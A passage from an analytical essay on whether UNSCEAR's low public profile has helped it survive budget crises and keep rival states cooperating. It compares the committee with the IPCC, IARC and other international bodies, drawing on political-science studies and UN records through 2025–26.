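A low profile could protect a scientific body even if nobody planned it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives the clearest account of how in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argues that when voters ignore an issue, politicians gain little by mastering it or fighting over it, so they leave it to the people who know and care most about it. For takeovers, those people are company managers, who work through expert committees and quiet lobbying. Once voters take an interest, politicians have a reason to step in, and the managers often lose.

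The theory suggests that specialists can keep control of UNSCEAR for as long as the public ignores it. Seitz's attack on the IPCC drew wide attention because readers already knew that the climate mattered. It would have been hard to get a newspaper to publish an article alleging that someone had tampered with an UNSCEAR chapter on thyroid doses.

But Culpepper's theory is about power, and offers no assurance that the people who hold it will use it well. Company managers win under quiet politics whether or not the rules they prefer are good for anyone else. The theory also implies that only specialists will defend an unknown body, which may be enough if they have allies in the relevant ministry. *UNSCEAR Back on the Job* (Jaworowski, 2003) reports that scientific publications raised the alarm when UNSCEAR ran out of money in 2002.

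### Room to change one's mind, and suspicion of secrecy

Privacy also makes it easier to concede a point. A scientist who has told a newspaper that fallout is harmless will find it embarrassing to tell a colleague the opposite a week later. Members of Appleyard's working groups could change their position without contradicting anything on record.

Privacy can make it easier for people to change their minds, but it doesn't make them want to, so they may not change their minds much even in private. Bo Lindell, a Swedish radiation scientist, was a scientific secretary for both UNSCEAR and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Interviewed by the historian Toshihiro Higuchi in 2012 (*ICRP Oral History Project*), he recalled how hard it had been to persuade colleagues that they might have been wrong. Some could not accept a view that conflicted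 with what he called their indoctrination. Others, such as the British specialist John Dunster, would accept whatever conclusion an argument led to. Lindell attributed the difference to honesty and intelligence.

Lindell also had a bad experience when quiet work became public. As head of Sweden's radiation protection institute, he knew that some homes contained building materials that gave off radon, which causes lung cancer. His institute had no power to ban the materials. It sent figures to the authorities and broadcasters, but the broadcasters did not want to frighten people. Then it found a group of houses on uranium waste. Lindell's staff decided to tell the local building committee before the residents, because the committee would have to deal with the problem. Sweden's biggest newspaper heard about the meeting and published the story. The institute received about a thousand calls a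 day, some from people in tears, and critics accused it of keeping the danger secret.

The accusation was largely unfair, since the institute had tried to publicise the wider problem. But people who learn from a newspaper that their house is radioactive are unlikely to care whether committees were informed in the proper order. The uproar also led to a government inquiry and Swedish laws on building materials, neither of which the pamphlets had achieved.

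UNSCEAR faces a milder form of the same suspicion. An article on the website of NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, accuses the IAEA and UNSCEAR of "minimalist reporting" on Chernobyl. Even if the charge is wrong, closed meetings make it harder to answer. The IPCC could respond to Seitz by pointing to its written procedures and review comments. A committee that keeps no record of its deliberations can point to its published reasoning, but it cannot show how it settled disagreements.

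### Technical language, and the people who speak it

States that would never agree on whether nuclear power is good may well agree on how to add up radiation doses. Lucile Maertens and Marieke Louis argue in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021) that international organisations keep working by presenting what they do as technical, even when it has large political consequences. This depoliticisation is often professional routine, and Maertens and Louis do not assume that anyone intends it.

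UNSCEAR's way of measuring fallout is a good example. Most people received only a tiny dose from nuclear tests, so, as Blix pointed out in his speech, individual doses could not have illustrated the damage. The committee therefore used the collective dose, which adds up the doses of everyone exposed. If a million people each receive 1 millisievert (a unit of dose that allows for biological harm), the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. It is the same if 10,000 people each receive 100 millisieverts, although each of them has received 100 times as much radiation.

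The committee also counted doses in the future. If r(t) is the average dose rate that a test causes t years after the explosion, its dose commitment is the total over all time:

D = ∫₀^∞ r(t) dt

For a substance that decays within weeks, nearly all of D falls on people alive at the time of the test. Carbon-14 takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity, so most of its contribution to D falls on people not yet born. The formula gives their doses the same weight as anyone else's, which is a defensible moral choice. Lindell, who published an article on the concept in 1960, told Higuchi that a person could say they did not care about future generations, and that nothing showed this view to be wrong. He and his colleagues did not realise they were making ethical choices until the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette pointed it out many years later.

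A public debate in 1960 about how much the unborn should count might have gone on for a long time, but the question hardly came up because it took the form of a term in an equation. This probably helped states with opposed interests to accept the same estimates. The hidden choice favoured caution here, but it could as easily have gone the other way. Lindee and colleagues object more generally that officials turned questions of risk and uncertainty into technical matters, usually with little or no input from the people exposed. In *Living in a Nuclear World*, Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato similarly ask how institutions and global networks of experts have taught societies to live with nuclear dangers. Lindee and colleagues also quote praise of UNSCEAR's reports as "impartial, dispassionate and scientific", which they call hyperbolic and attribute to Blix. The words came from the UN Secretary-General,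 Kofi Annan, whose anniversary message is in UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation*.

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed elaborate cost-benefit analysis because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept challenging its dams. Experts who feel secure prefer to rely on judgement. Nineteenth-century British actuaries, for example, told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their experience. On this view, publicity makes a scientific body more rigid but also easier to check. The IPCC fits this pattern, since it publishes its procedures and defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent. A body with a low profile needs such rules less, so its users depend more on the character of the people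 in it.

There were not many such people in radiation protection. Blix named five scientists who had set UNSCEAR's standards: Eizo Tajima, Dan Beninson, Edward Pochin, Rolf Sievert and Lindell. He praised UNSCEAR's scientists for also playing significant roles in the ICRP, so some of the people who assessed the risks also recommended the limits. Lindell remembered that the backing of Dunster, Beninson and a few others who followed the logic of his ideas was enough to persuade the rest of the ICRP. He said that the ICRP's vice-chairmen became chairmen almost automatically, as they did at UNSCEAR.

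The members of a circle like this can be able and honest and still share blind spots. They can also depend on one powerful institution. According to *1945–1964 WHO’s Right to Health?*, AEC experts dominated the actual work on radiation at the World Health Organization. James Neel, who had studied the survivors of the atomic bombs, chaired a 1959 study of places with high natural radiation. His group included a director of the AEC's biology and medicine division and relied on data from Project Sunshine, the AEC's investigation of fallout.

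### Time to find errors, and too few readers

The last possible benefit comes from having time more than from a low profile, though a low profile helps because nobody is pressing for an answer. Appleyard gives the example of strontium-90, a radioactive metal that collects in bone. To work out its risk, UNSCEAR's scientists had to map where it fell. They found that the fallout was heaviest at about the latitudes where most people live, which many specialists had not suspected. This doubled every estimate of the worldwide risk, so a quick calculation that assumed the strontium was spread evenly over the globe would have been wrong by a factor of two.

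That work took less than two and a half years, about half as long as the recent radiotherapy study, and the scientists did it under worldwide attention. Careful checking takes time, but it may not need as much as UNSCEAR now takes, and it does not need a low profile.

Obscurity may even let errors survive. In 2007 an IPCC report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. The panel's reviewers had let the passage through. Outside scientists and journalists pursued it, and in January 2010 the IPCC had to admit the mistake. A less famous panel would have escaped this humiliation, perhaps because the wrong date would have stayed in print.

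These mechanisms can operate together, so UNSCEAR might be safe from attack in most years and helpless when its budget came up for approval. They do predict different things:

| Feature | If it protects authority | If it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know the body | Political attacks are rare, and cluster after accidents that put radiation in the news | Governments cut its budget in quiet years, and only specialists protest |
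| Members argue in private | Delegates shift position between draft and final text, and national blocs are weaker than in public talks | Users discount sound findings once they learn how members reached them |
| Findings are technical | States with opposed nuclear policies use the same estimates | Exposed people reject the estimates, and the same few experts both assess risks and recommend limits |
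| Work is unhurried | Later studies seldom overturn its conclusions | Mistakes stay in print for years because few outsiders read closely |

The predictions about attacks and defenders are the easiest to check, because budgets and resolutions are documented. Those about private argument are the hardest, because when a working group keeps no minutes, there is no record of who conceded.

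## Has a low profile helped UNSCEAR survive?

UNSCEAR ran short of money before it cancelled its 2002 annual session, and short of staff before it postponed the session planned for May 2026. No politician had campaigned against it in either case. The IPCC has survived much fiercer public attacks than any UNSCEAR has faced.

### The crisis of 2002

UNSCEAR's budget was halved to $674,000 for 2002 and 2003. The deepest cut was to the fees and travel of outside consultants, the specialists who review the literature for its studies. The committee had $180,000 for them in each two-year budget in the early 1990s, $52,000 in 2000–01, and about half of that in 2002–03. Norman Gentner, the scientific secretary, told Physics Today that the consultants were "world-level people" who received a pittance, and that the committee could no longer function. It called off its session in the spring of 2002 and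 planned to meet only once in two years.

Gentner blamed general cost-cutting at the UN and some bad luck. UNSCEAR had no scientific secretary to argue for it during the last round of budget negotiations, and UNEP, which passes on the committee's money, had not made up for this. People on and around the committee described relations with UNEP in terms ranging from "neutral" to "benign neglect" to "a divorce would help". The General Assembly had told UNEP in 2001 to go on supporting the committee's work, but Joyce Lipsztein, the Brazilian scientist who chaired UNSCEAR, said that this had not happened.

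Zbigniew Jaworowski, Poland's representative, had a more dramatic explanation. He said that the UN had all but stopped UNSCEAR's work because the committee had reported in 2000 that Chernobyl's radiation did very little harm to health. If he was right, the low profile failed to protect UNSCEAR the one time its findings really annoyed people.

The dates weaken Jaworowski's accusation. The UN adopts a budget before the period it covers, so it had settled the figure for 2000–01 by the end of 1999, before the Chernobyl findings came out. By then the consultants' fund had already lost $128,000 of the roughly $154,000 it would lose in total. Resentment could still have influenced the final halving, but the magazine printed no evidence that it did. Jaworowski dropped the accusation in a letter the following June and blamed several years of cuts by UNEP. He also had a cause of his own, since he rejected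 the assumption behind radiation limits that even the smallest dose does some harm, and hoped UNSCEAR would help to overturn it.

Gentner's explanation is better but incomplete. The UN's regular budget stayed at around $2.5 billion for each two-year period from the mid-1990s, so it fell after inflation, but by far less than half. UNSCEAR therefore lost much more than its share. The most likely reason is that administrators with a fixed total had to cut something, and a little-known committee with nobody in the secretary's office could do little to resist.

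Funding returned quickly once people complained. Several scientific publications covered the story in 2002, and Brazil's mission to the UN planned to raise it at the General Assembly that October. At the end of the year the Assembly urged UNEP to review and strengthen the committee's funding. When UNSCEAR met in January 2003, it had ten draft documents to discuss, so some work had evidently continued during what Jaworowski called its "two years of hibernation". He gave most of the credit to Gentner.

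UNSCEAR's supporters had to make its troubles public to get help. They needed only a few specialist magazines and one helpful government, which gives some support to the case for a low profile. But the rescue was only partial, and later in the decade the committee was still warning the Assembly that it depended on a single professional-grade officer.

### Money that the UN approved but did not release

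In 2023 the General Assembly approved a larger budget for UNSCEAR and two new posts in its secretariat. By the following spring the UN was short of cash, because member states were paying their dues late or not at all. It released only 60 per cent of UNSCEAR's approved non-staff budget, just enough to hold the 2024 session. Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Norway and Spain had given extra money through a trust fund. UNSCEAR was grateful but called this kind of funding "neither predictable nor sustainable".

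The next year was worse. Akleyev, Azizova and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the 72nd Session* that the chair, Sarah Baatout, opened the June 2025 session by discussing the finances. Several countries had cut or delayed their payments, the UN's budget for the year was down by about 20 per cent, and UNSCEAR's had shrunk with it. She asked the delegations to persuade their governments to donate. UNSCEAR had also spent nearly a year under an acting secretary, Tiberio Cabianca, before Paul Egerton took over that month. It was the second time that the tiny office had lacked a permanent secretary during a budget crisis.

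Attendance held up fairly well. The Russian delegates counted 120 experts from 29 member states, compared with 132 at the previous session. Iran and Sudan sent nobody, but both had stronger reasons to stay away than UNSCEAR's budget. Sudan was in a civil war, and Iran was at war with Israel that week. The committee approved two large studies of health effects. It then cut its plans for the next few years and decided to produce a shorter white paper on radiation and the eye instead of a full report. Senior specialists had become less willing to do the initial screening of a growing literature. The secretariat was considering giving this task to younger scientists or AI software, but setting up either would take money and leading experts' time.

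Publicity was among the first activities the secretariat cut. It paused its work with the media, did little on social media, and indefinitely postponed the anniversary edition of its popular booklet. The website had been translated into all six UN languages, but the translations had not been published. The secretariat turned down most of the delegations' ideas for informing the public better because they would take money and time. UNSCEAR's low profile in 2025 was partly a result of its lack of money, so it is hard to credit that low profile with the committee's survival.

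UNSCEAR had diplomatic support. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025), delivered to the UN General Assembly's Fourth Committee in October, called UNSCEAR a "unique scientific body" that needed stable money and staff, and asked the UN to finish recruiting for the vacant posts. Ukraine, Norway and other countries associated themselves with the statement. In December the General Assembly congratulated UNSCEAR on its anniversary, stressed that it needed to meet every year, and expressed the firm hope that it would keep its full budget. In the same resolution, the Assembly acknowledged that the UN had suspended recruitment. It also asked the Secretary-General to examine other ways of providing UNSCEAR with a secretariat, as part of the UN80 reform programme, and to report to the session that began in September 2026. This request revived, after more than twenty years, the idea of separating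 UNSCEAR from UNEP.

Praise for UNSCEAR did not fill its vacant posts. At the end of December 2025 the Assembly adopted a UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts across the organisation, according to *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research group that follows UN negotiations. By March half of UNSCEAR's eight posts were vacant. The Assembly had insisted on yearly sessions, but five months later there was no session.

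These cuts are weaker evidence about the effects of a low profile than those of 2002, because the UN was short of money everywhere and well-known parts of it suffered too. They are better evidence that small bodies are more vulnerable to cuts. UNSCEAR lost four people, which was half its office, while an agency with a thousand staff could lose as many and carry on. Slow work is another weakness, because the damage isn't immediately visible when a six-year study loses its budget. The committee has already delayed the end of its work on the nervous system from 2027 to 2029, and few people outside radiation science will have noticed.

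### The IPCC under attack

The IPCC's worst crisis began in November 2009, about three weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, when someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from a server at the University of East Anglia in England. Many were between scientists who wrote for the IPCC. In one, from 2004, Phil Jones, the head of the university's Climatic Research Unit, promised to keep two papers that he considered poor out of the panel's next report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report cited both papers. An independent inquiry led by Muir Russell, a retired Scottish civil servant, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt and that their behaviour had not undermined the IPCC's conclusions, but criticised them for not being open enough with their data and their critics.

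The mistake about Himalayan glaciers became a scandal in the same winter. The panel had taken the date of 2035 from a publication by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. In November 2009 the Indian environment ministry published a paper by the geologist Vijay Raina, who saw no sign of such rapid melting. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Two months later the panel had to withdraw its claim. Pachauri's remark had turned a small error into a story about arrogance, and newspapers began looking for other errors.

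In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, led the review. His committee reported in August that the assessment process had worked well overall, but that the IPCC's management had not kept up with its growth and that the panel had responded too slowly when people found errors. Some reviewers had queried the passage on the glaciers, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly.

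Governments acted on much of this advice over the next two years. They created an executive committee to make decisions between the panel's full meetings, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, wrote a procedure for correcting errors, and strengthened the duties of review editors. The 2011 revision of the panel's rules came out of the same effort. UNSCEAR's way of reaching conclusions has never had an outside review on this scale. The UN's auditors looked at its administration instead. A small committee with few critics can go for decades without anyone asking for such a review.

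The attacks cost the IPCC some money, though not for long. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted to bar American contributions to the panel, but the final budget law left out the restriction. In 2017 the Trump administration stopped paying. The United States had been the panel's largest contributor, typically giving around $2 million a year. France, Britain and other European governments promised to pay more, with President Macron making the pledge at that year's climate conference. The United States began contributing again in 2021.

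In 2002, about $150,000 over two years would have restored UNSCEAR's fund for consultants to its old level, but no president spoke up for it, and nobody acted until the committee had missed a session. The IPCC's fame, by contrast, brought it generous defenders as well as determined enemies. The comparison is not quite fair, because European leaders wanted to show where they stood on climate policy and might have cared less about an equally famous body with a duller subject.

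Governments also continued to rely on the panel. It published its next full assessment in 2013 and 2014, and at the end of 2015 the governments meeting in Paris asked it for the special report on 1.5°C, five years after many newspapers had treated the panel as discredited.

### Which bodies did the United States leave in January 2026?

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering American departments to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 35 listed as outside the UN and 31 as within it. For the UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending American participation or funding as far as the law allowed.

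The IPCC is on the list of bodies outside the UN, although two UN agencies founded it. So is IPBES, which does similar work on biodiversity. The list of UN bodies includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, UN Women, the UN Population Fund and the United Nations University. UNSCEAR and UNEP are on neither list. Later that month the United States also completed its departure from the World Health Organization (WHO), a year after giving notice.

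The memorandum is weak evidence that a low profile protected UNSCEAR. The IPCC, which is better known, lost its most powerful member when the United States withdrew, while UNSCEAR kept its US membership. But the memorandum also lists little-known bodies, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories. The administration had ordered a review of every international organisation to which the United States belonged, so obscure bodies would have been reviewed too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is far better known than UNSCEAR, was not on the list.

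UNSCEAR's subject explains the pattern better than its low profile does. The administration objected mainly to work on climate, migration and what it regarded as progressive social causes. It did not object to work on nuclear safety or radiation medicine. American scientists remained prominent in UNSCEAR's work. Lawrence Dauer co-led the study of the heart and circulation that the committee approved at its June 2025 session, and Kerry O'Banion leads the study of the nervous system. At that session, the American delegation also suggested a platform for collecting data on people's exposure to radiation.

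American policy has hurt UNSCEAR despite its low profile. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget and by early 2026 owed it more than $2 billion. UNSCEAR depends on that budget, so it suffers when the United States does not pay, even if American officials have never heard of it. The IPCC relies mainly on voluntary contributions to its own trust fund, which leaves it exposed to a single hostile donor but partly protects it from the UN's cash crisis. In this case, a body's source of funding mattered at least as much as its public profile.

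For the IPCC, the memorandum formalized a break that had begun a year earlier. In February 2025 the administration had kept American officials away from a panel meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA had ended its support for the unit that assists the working group on mitigation. A group of American universities and scientific societies then nominated authors in the government's place, so American scientists are still writing for the panel. UNSCEAR would have more trouble arranging this, because its members are national delegations and it recruits its experts largely through them.

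### A quiet agency that became famous

A scientific body may have little control over its profile, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) in Lyon shows. IARC was founded in 1965 as the WHO's cancer agency, and since the early 1970s it has convened experts to judge whether particular chemicals, occupations and habits can cause cancer. Regulators and cancer researchers knew these assessments well, but most other people knew of them only from occasional headlines, such as those about mobile phones in 2011.

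In March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met at IARC in Lyon to assess several pesticides. They classed glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They had found limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, stronger evidence in laboratory animals, and signs that the chemical could damage DNA. IARC's categories describe hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, and not the risk from ordinary use. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency took a similar view.

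IARC followed roughly the procedure it had followed for decades, but more money depended on the answer. Glyphosate was the active ingredient of Roundup, which earned its maker, Monsanto, billions of dollars a year, and people with lymphoma soon began to sue the company. Internal documents disclosed in these lawsuits show that Monsanto had planned before the meeting to "orchestrate outcry" over the result. In 2018 a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which the courts later reduced. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed in 2020 to pay up to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle such claims.

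The main American chemical trade association launched a campaign against IARC's methods, and Republican committee chairs in Congress questioned why the US National Institutes of Health funded the agency. In 2017 Reuters reported that several statements in a draft chapter on animal studies, which said that glyphosate had not caused tumours, had been removed or replaced in the published version. IARC answered that drafts are part of a confidential deliberation and that the purpose of the meeting is to change them. It had already asked its experts not to give drafts to people who requested them. This was a reasonable way to protect frank discussion, but it looked like concealment to anyone who already distrusted the agency.

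IARC's low profile had not prevented the attack, but its programme survived the dispute intact even after the agency lost that profile. IARC revised the guidelines for its evaluations in 2019 and continued to publish evaluations, and China joined as a member state in 2021.

UNSCEAR has probably avoided a similar experience because few of its findings threaten a single company with ruin. A lawyer who wants to prove that a product caused a client's cancer will find IARC's one-line verdicts more useful than a table of excess relative risks. If UNSCEAR's review of some form of medical imaging ever supported thousands of lawsuits, the committee would become famous and would have to answer its critics with a staff of eight, or four.

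### What kills international organisations?

Political scientists have studied how long international organisations last by collecting data on hundreds of them. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni of Cambridge has traced their creation and termination over two centuries. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra studied which design features are associated with lasting longer. Julia Gray examined whether organisations that exist on paper still do anything.

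| Study | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Gray, *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) | Economic organisations, 1948–2013 | About 52 per cent were active, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies" that existed but did little |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, *Death of International Organizations* (2020) | 561 organisations founded since 1815 | More than a third had ceased to exist |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) | Organisations from 1815 to 2016 | Outside shocks such as wars were a leading cause of death; young organisations and those with few members were more likely to end |
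| Debre and Dijkstra, *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021) | 150 organisations, 1815–2014 | The size of the secretariat was the only feature of design that significantly predicted survival |

Debre and Dijkstra used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that an organisation will die in a given year if it has lasted until then. In the commonest version, the hazard for an organisation with feature x is

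h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t and β measures how much the feature matters. If β is negative, organisations with more of the feature tend to live longer. For the number of staff, Debre and Dijkstra found that they do. They also looked at how organisations take decisions and how flexible their rules are, and found no clear effect.

They argue that a large secretariat can help an organisation adapt when governments lose interest or fall out. Its officials want to keep their jobs, know the rules, have contacts in national ministries, and can find new tasks when the old ones become unpopular. UNSCEAR's experience in 2001 fits this argument rather well, because its budget suffered when it had no senior official to speak for it and recovered after a capable one arrived.

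The finding weakens the case for keeping a tiny staff as a way to survive, but it calls for some caution. Governments give more staff to organisations they value, so a large secretariat may be a sign of support as much as a cause of survival. The data sets also consist mainly of organisations that states set up by treaty, whereas UNSCEAR is a committee of the General Assembly, which rarely abolishes its committees and can give them some support. A small budget may even help in one respect, because closing UNSCEAR in 2002 would have saved only about $340,000 a year, hardly enough to justify a dispute with Brazil.

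Gray uses the term "zombies" for organisations that still exist but do little, and they show why survival alone is a poor measure of an organisation's health. A researcher who checked only whether the UN had dissolved UNSCEAR would have recorded it as alive in 2001 and 2002. Gray found that organisations stayed active when they could attract good staff and give them some freedom, and she used the appeal of the headquarters city as one sign of whether an organisation could recruit. On this measure the move to Vienna did UNSCEAR no harm, because the city is a very pleasant place to live, but this is of little use while the UN has frozen recruitment.

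None of these studies measured publicity. To test whether a low profile helps, someone would have to count how often newspapers mentioned each organisation in its early years and then see which ones lasted.

### Why one survivor proves little

Without such a study, the argument for a low profile rests heavily on the fact that UNSCEAR is quiet and has reached the age of seventy. A rough calculation shows how little this adds. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures imply that somewhat over 60 per cent of all organisations survived to the end of her period. Suppose that a quiet body has a 60 per cent chance of lasting if a low profile makes no difference, and an 80 per cent chance if a low profile helps. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and then learns that one quiet body has lasted, should raise the probability that a low profile helps to

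(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The numbers are invented, apart from the 60 per cent, but the result does not depend much on them. Because survival is common, one more survivor should raise a sensible person's confidence that a low profile helps only from 50 per cent to 57 per cent.

Even this is too generous, because people noticed UNSCEAR because it had lasted, and quiet committees that died are hard to remember. One of these was the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up after the Villach conference of 1985. It had a handful of experts, very little money and almost no public profile. Governments preferred a panel that they controlled, and the group held its last meeting in 1990, two years after the IPCC began. The IPCC, which was larger and more conspicuous, took over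 its subject. This is only one case, however, and it deserves the same caution as UNSCEAR.

UNSCEAR's own history is a slightly better test, because public interest in radiation has risen and fallen while the committee's mandate and methods have changed much less. If a low profile protected the committee, it should have been safest when public interest was low. But its budget halved in the decade before 2002, a quiet period between the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. The General Assembly enlarged the committee in December 1986 and December 2011, each time within nine months of a major nuclear accident. This evidence is weak too, because several of the states that joined in 2011 had been asking for a seat since well before Fukushima, and the enlargements of 1973 and 2021 did not follow an accident.

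## Does low publicity help rival states agree on science?

Rival governments have worked together on UNSCEAR since 1956, through the Cold War and the war in Ukraine. The committee's low profile may have helped, although it did little for the budget. But comparison with other bodies suggests that the main reason is UNSCEAR's narrow question, because the answers do not commit any government to act. At least one equally obscure scientific body has split, while the IPCC has held together at some very public moments.

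### Rivals inside UNSCEAR

When UNSCEAR first met, in New York in March 1956, American and Soviet scientists had few other places to compare what they knew about fallout. Yasuhito Sasaki, who chaired the committee fifty years later, said that governments were then very hesitant to talk about radiation and that UNSCEAR's meetings were one place where they exchanged information. His remarks appear in the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006), an anniversary press release that probably presents the committee favourably.

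Low publicity cannot explain the compromise that rival states reached in UNSCEAR's first report, in 1958, because it was the most eagerly awaited report the committee has ever written. The scientists brought their governments' positions with them. The Soviet Union, which had just suspended its own nuclear tests, wanted the report to call for an immediate end to all testing, but the majority refused. The committee wrote instead that ending contamination by nuclear explosions would benefit human health, as would avoiding unnecessary medical exposure, and that decisions about controlling these sources lay outside its work. The Americans accepted a sentence they could have found awkward, and the Soviet delegation gave up a demand that its government was making everywhere else. Both could do so because the committee had no power to recommend anything.

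The UN General Assembly has sometimes treated atomic radiation as a controversial subject. In December 1973, when France and China were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the Assembly held a recorded vote on one part of its resolution on atomic radiation. It adopted that part by 117 votes to none, with five abstentions.

China joined UNSCEAR after fallout had stopped being a contentious issue for it. It held its last atmospheric test in 1980 and announced in March 1986 that there would be no more, and the UN General Assembly invited it to join that December. Belarus and Ukraine, which along with Russia had received the worst of Chernobyl's fallout, both joined in 2011, when all three governments were on speaking terms. Iran's admission is more surprising, because the Assembly approved it without a vote on 9 December 2021, while diplomats in Vienna were trying to revive the agreement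 that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Attendance at UNSCEAR's sessions stayed high after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to the United Nations, 25 of the 27 member states attended in June 2019. The UN Information Service counted 30 of 31 in May 2024, and 29 attended in June 2025. Five members, including Russia and Iran, made statements at the 2024 session. Russian scientists also kept publishing accounts of the sessions for their colleagues at home, as Akleyev et al. did in 2025.

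Attendance shows only that delegations came. Ukraine, with its single delegate, may not have had much opportunity to quarrel with anyone.

Disputes are easier to see in the Assembly's yearly debate on UNSCEAR, which is public. In October 2022, Russia's representative praised UNSCEAR's reports, welcomed its four new members and said that it should remain "depoliticized and purely scientific". Israel objected to the draft resolution's paragraph welcoming Iran. China accused Japan of deciding on its own to discharge contaminated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea, and Japan replied that the water was treated and would be far below the regulatory limit. The Fourth Committee nevertheless approved the resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Completes Its Work on Decolonization with 16 More Texts*.

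"Without a vote" means that no state insisted on one. A government that dislikes a sentence can let the text pass and then put its objection on record, as Israel did. China and Japan repeated their argument in October 2023, two months after the discharge began, and the Holy See raised the danger of fighting near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Draft Resolution on Atomic Radiation* reports that the committee again approved the draft without a vote, and EnPress records the same result for 2024. The European Union's October 2025 statement, which Ukraine supported, did not mention Russia or the war.

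By then the Assembly was voting on much that it had once adopted without a vote. That autumn, the First Committee held recorded votes on 49 of its 63 texts, according to the United Nations. The table compares the resolution on UNSCEAR with some others on technical or nuclear subjects. The Chernobyl figures come from the United Nations' *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*, and the rest come from a list of Assembly votes published by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026).

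| Resolution, late 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) | No vote | | |
| Prohibition of dumping radioactive wastes | No vote | | |
| Peaceful uses of outer space | 171 | 1 | 0 |
| Assistance in mine action | 166 | 1 | 2 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 176 | 1 | 3 |
| Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 146 | 2 | 1 |
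| Consequences of the Chernobyl disaster | 97 | 8 | 39 |

The Chernobyl vote is the most useful comparison, because it concerned an accident that UNSCEAR has studied at length. Belarus had traditionally written the Assembly's text on Chernobyl, but in December 2025 Ukraine submitted its own, arguing that Belarus had lost any moral standing to do so. The Assembly voted on which text to take first, on an amendment to Ukraine's text, on the text itself, and on whether it still needed to consider the Belarusian one. Russia, China and the United States all opposed Ukraine's text, for different reasons. Kyiv Post's *US Votes Against UN Resolution on Chornobyl Disaster* reports that the Americans said they objected to its references to the UN's 2030 development goals, not to anything about Ukraine or nuclear safety.

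Few newspapers outside the region covered this quarrel, so publicity is a poor explanation for it. The governments were arguing about who spoke for the victims and who was to blame for new damage to the plant. UNSCEAR does not need to take a position on either question.

The states also disagreed about spelling. Belarus proposed an amendment that would have changed the Ukrainian "Chornobyl" to the Russian "Chernobyl", and the Assembly rejected it by 58 votes to 16, with 61 abstentions. UNSCEAR's report on its 2024 session, which Russia and Belarus attended as members, already used "Chornobyl". UN editors may simply have applied their house style, so the spelling isn't good evidence that the Russian delegates quietly conceded the point.

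The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, another little-known scientific body, did split over the war. Founded in 1902, it advises governments on fish stocks in the North Atlantic. In March 2022 it suspended Russia's delegates and experts. Its other members, all European or North American states and most already imposing sanctions on Russia, could make this decision themselves. The General Assembly decides which states sit on UNSCEAR, and Russia has more support there. But the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council that April, so it could act against Russia when enough governments wanted to. UNSCEAR's low profile may have helped it avoid a split, since removing Russia from a radiation committee would have drawn little attention as a protest.

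### The IPCC's argument about dates

The IPCC also kept working through the first days of the war. Its member governments were meeting by video link to approve a summary on the impacts of climate change when Russia invaded, and some of Ukraine's delegates had to take shelter. At the closing session, the Ukrainian scientist Svitlana Krakovska linked the war to fossil fuels, and Oleg Anisimov, a Russian delegate, apologised on behalf of Russians who had been unable to prevent the conflict. The meeting was closed to the public, but newspapers soon quoted both of them. The panel published its report on schedule on 28 February, four days after the invasion.

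Governments have had much more trouble agreeing on when the IPCC should finish the reports of its seventh assessment. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their collective progress on climate change every five years in the global stocktake, which is next due to finish in November 2028. The panel's scientific leaders proposed completing all three main reports by about mid-2028 so that negotiators could use them.

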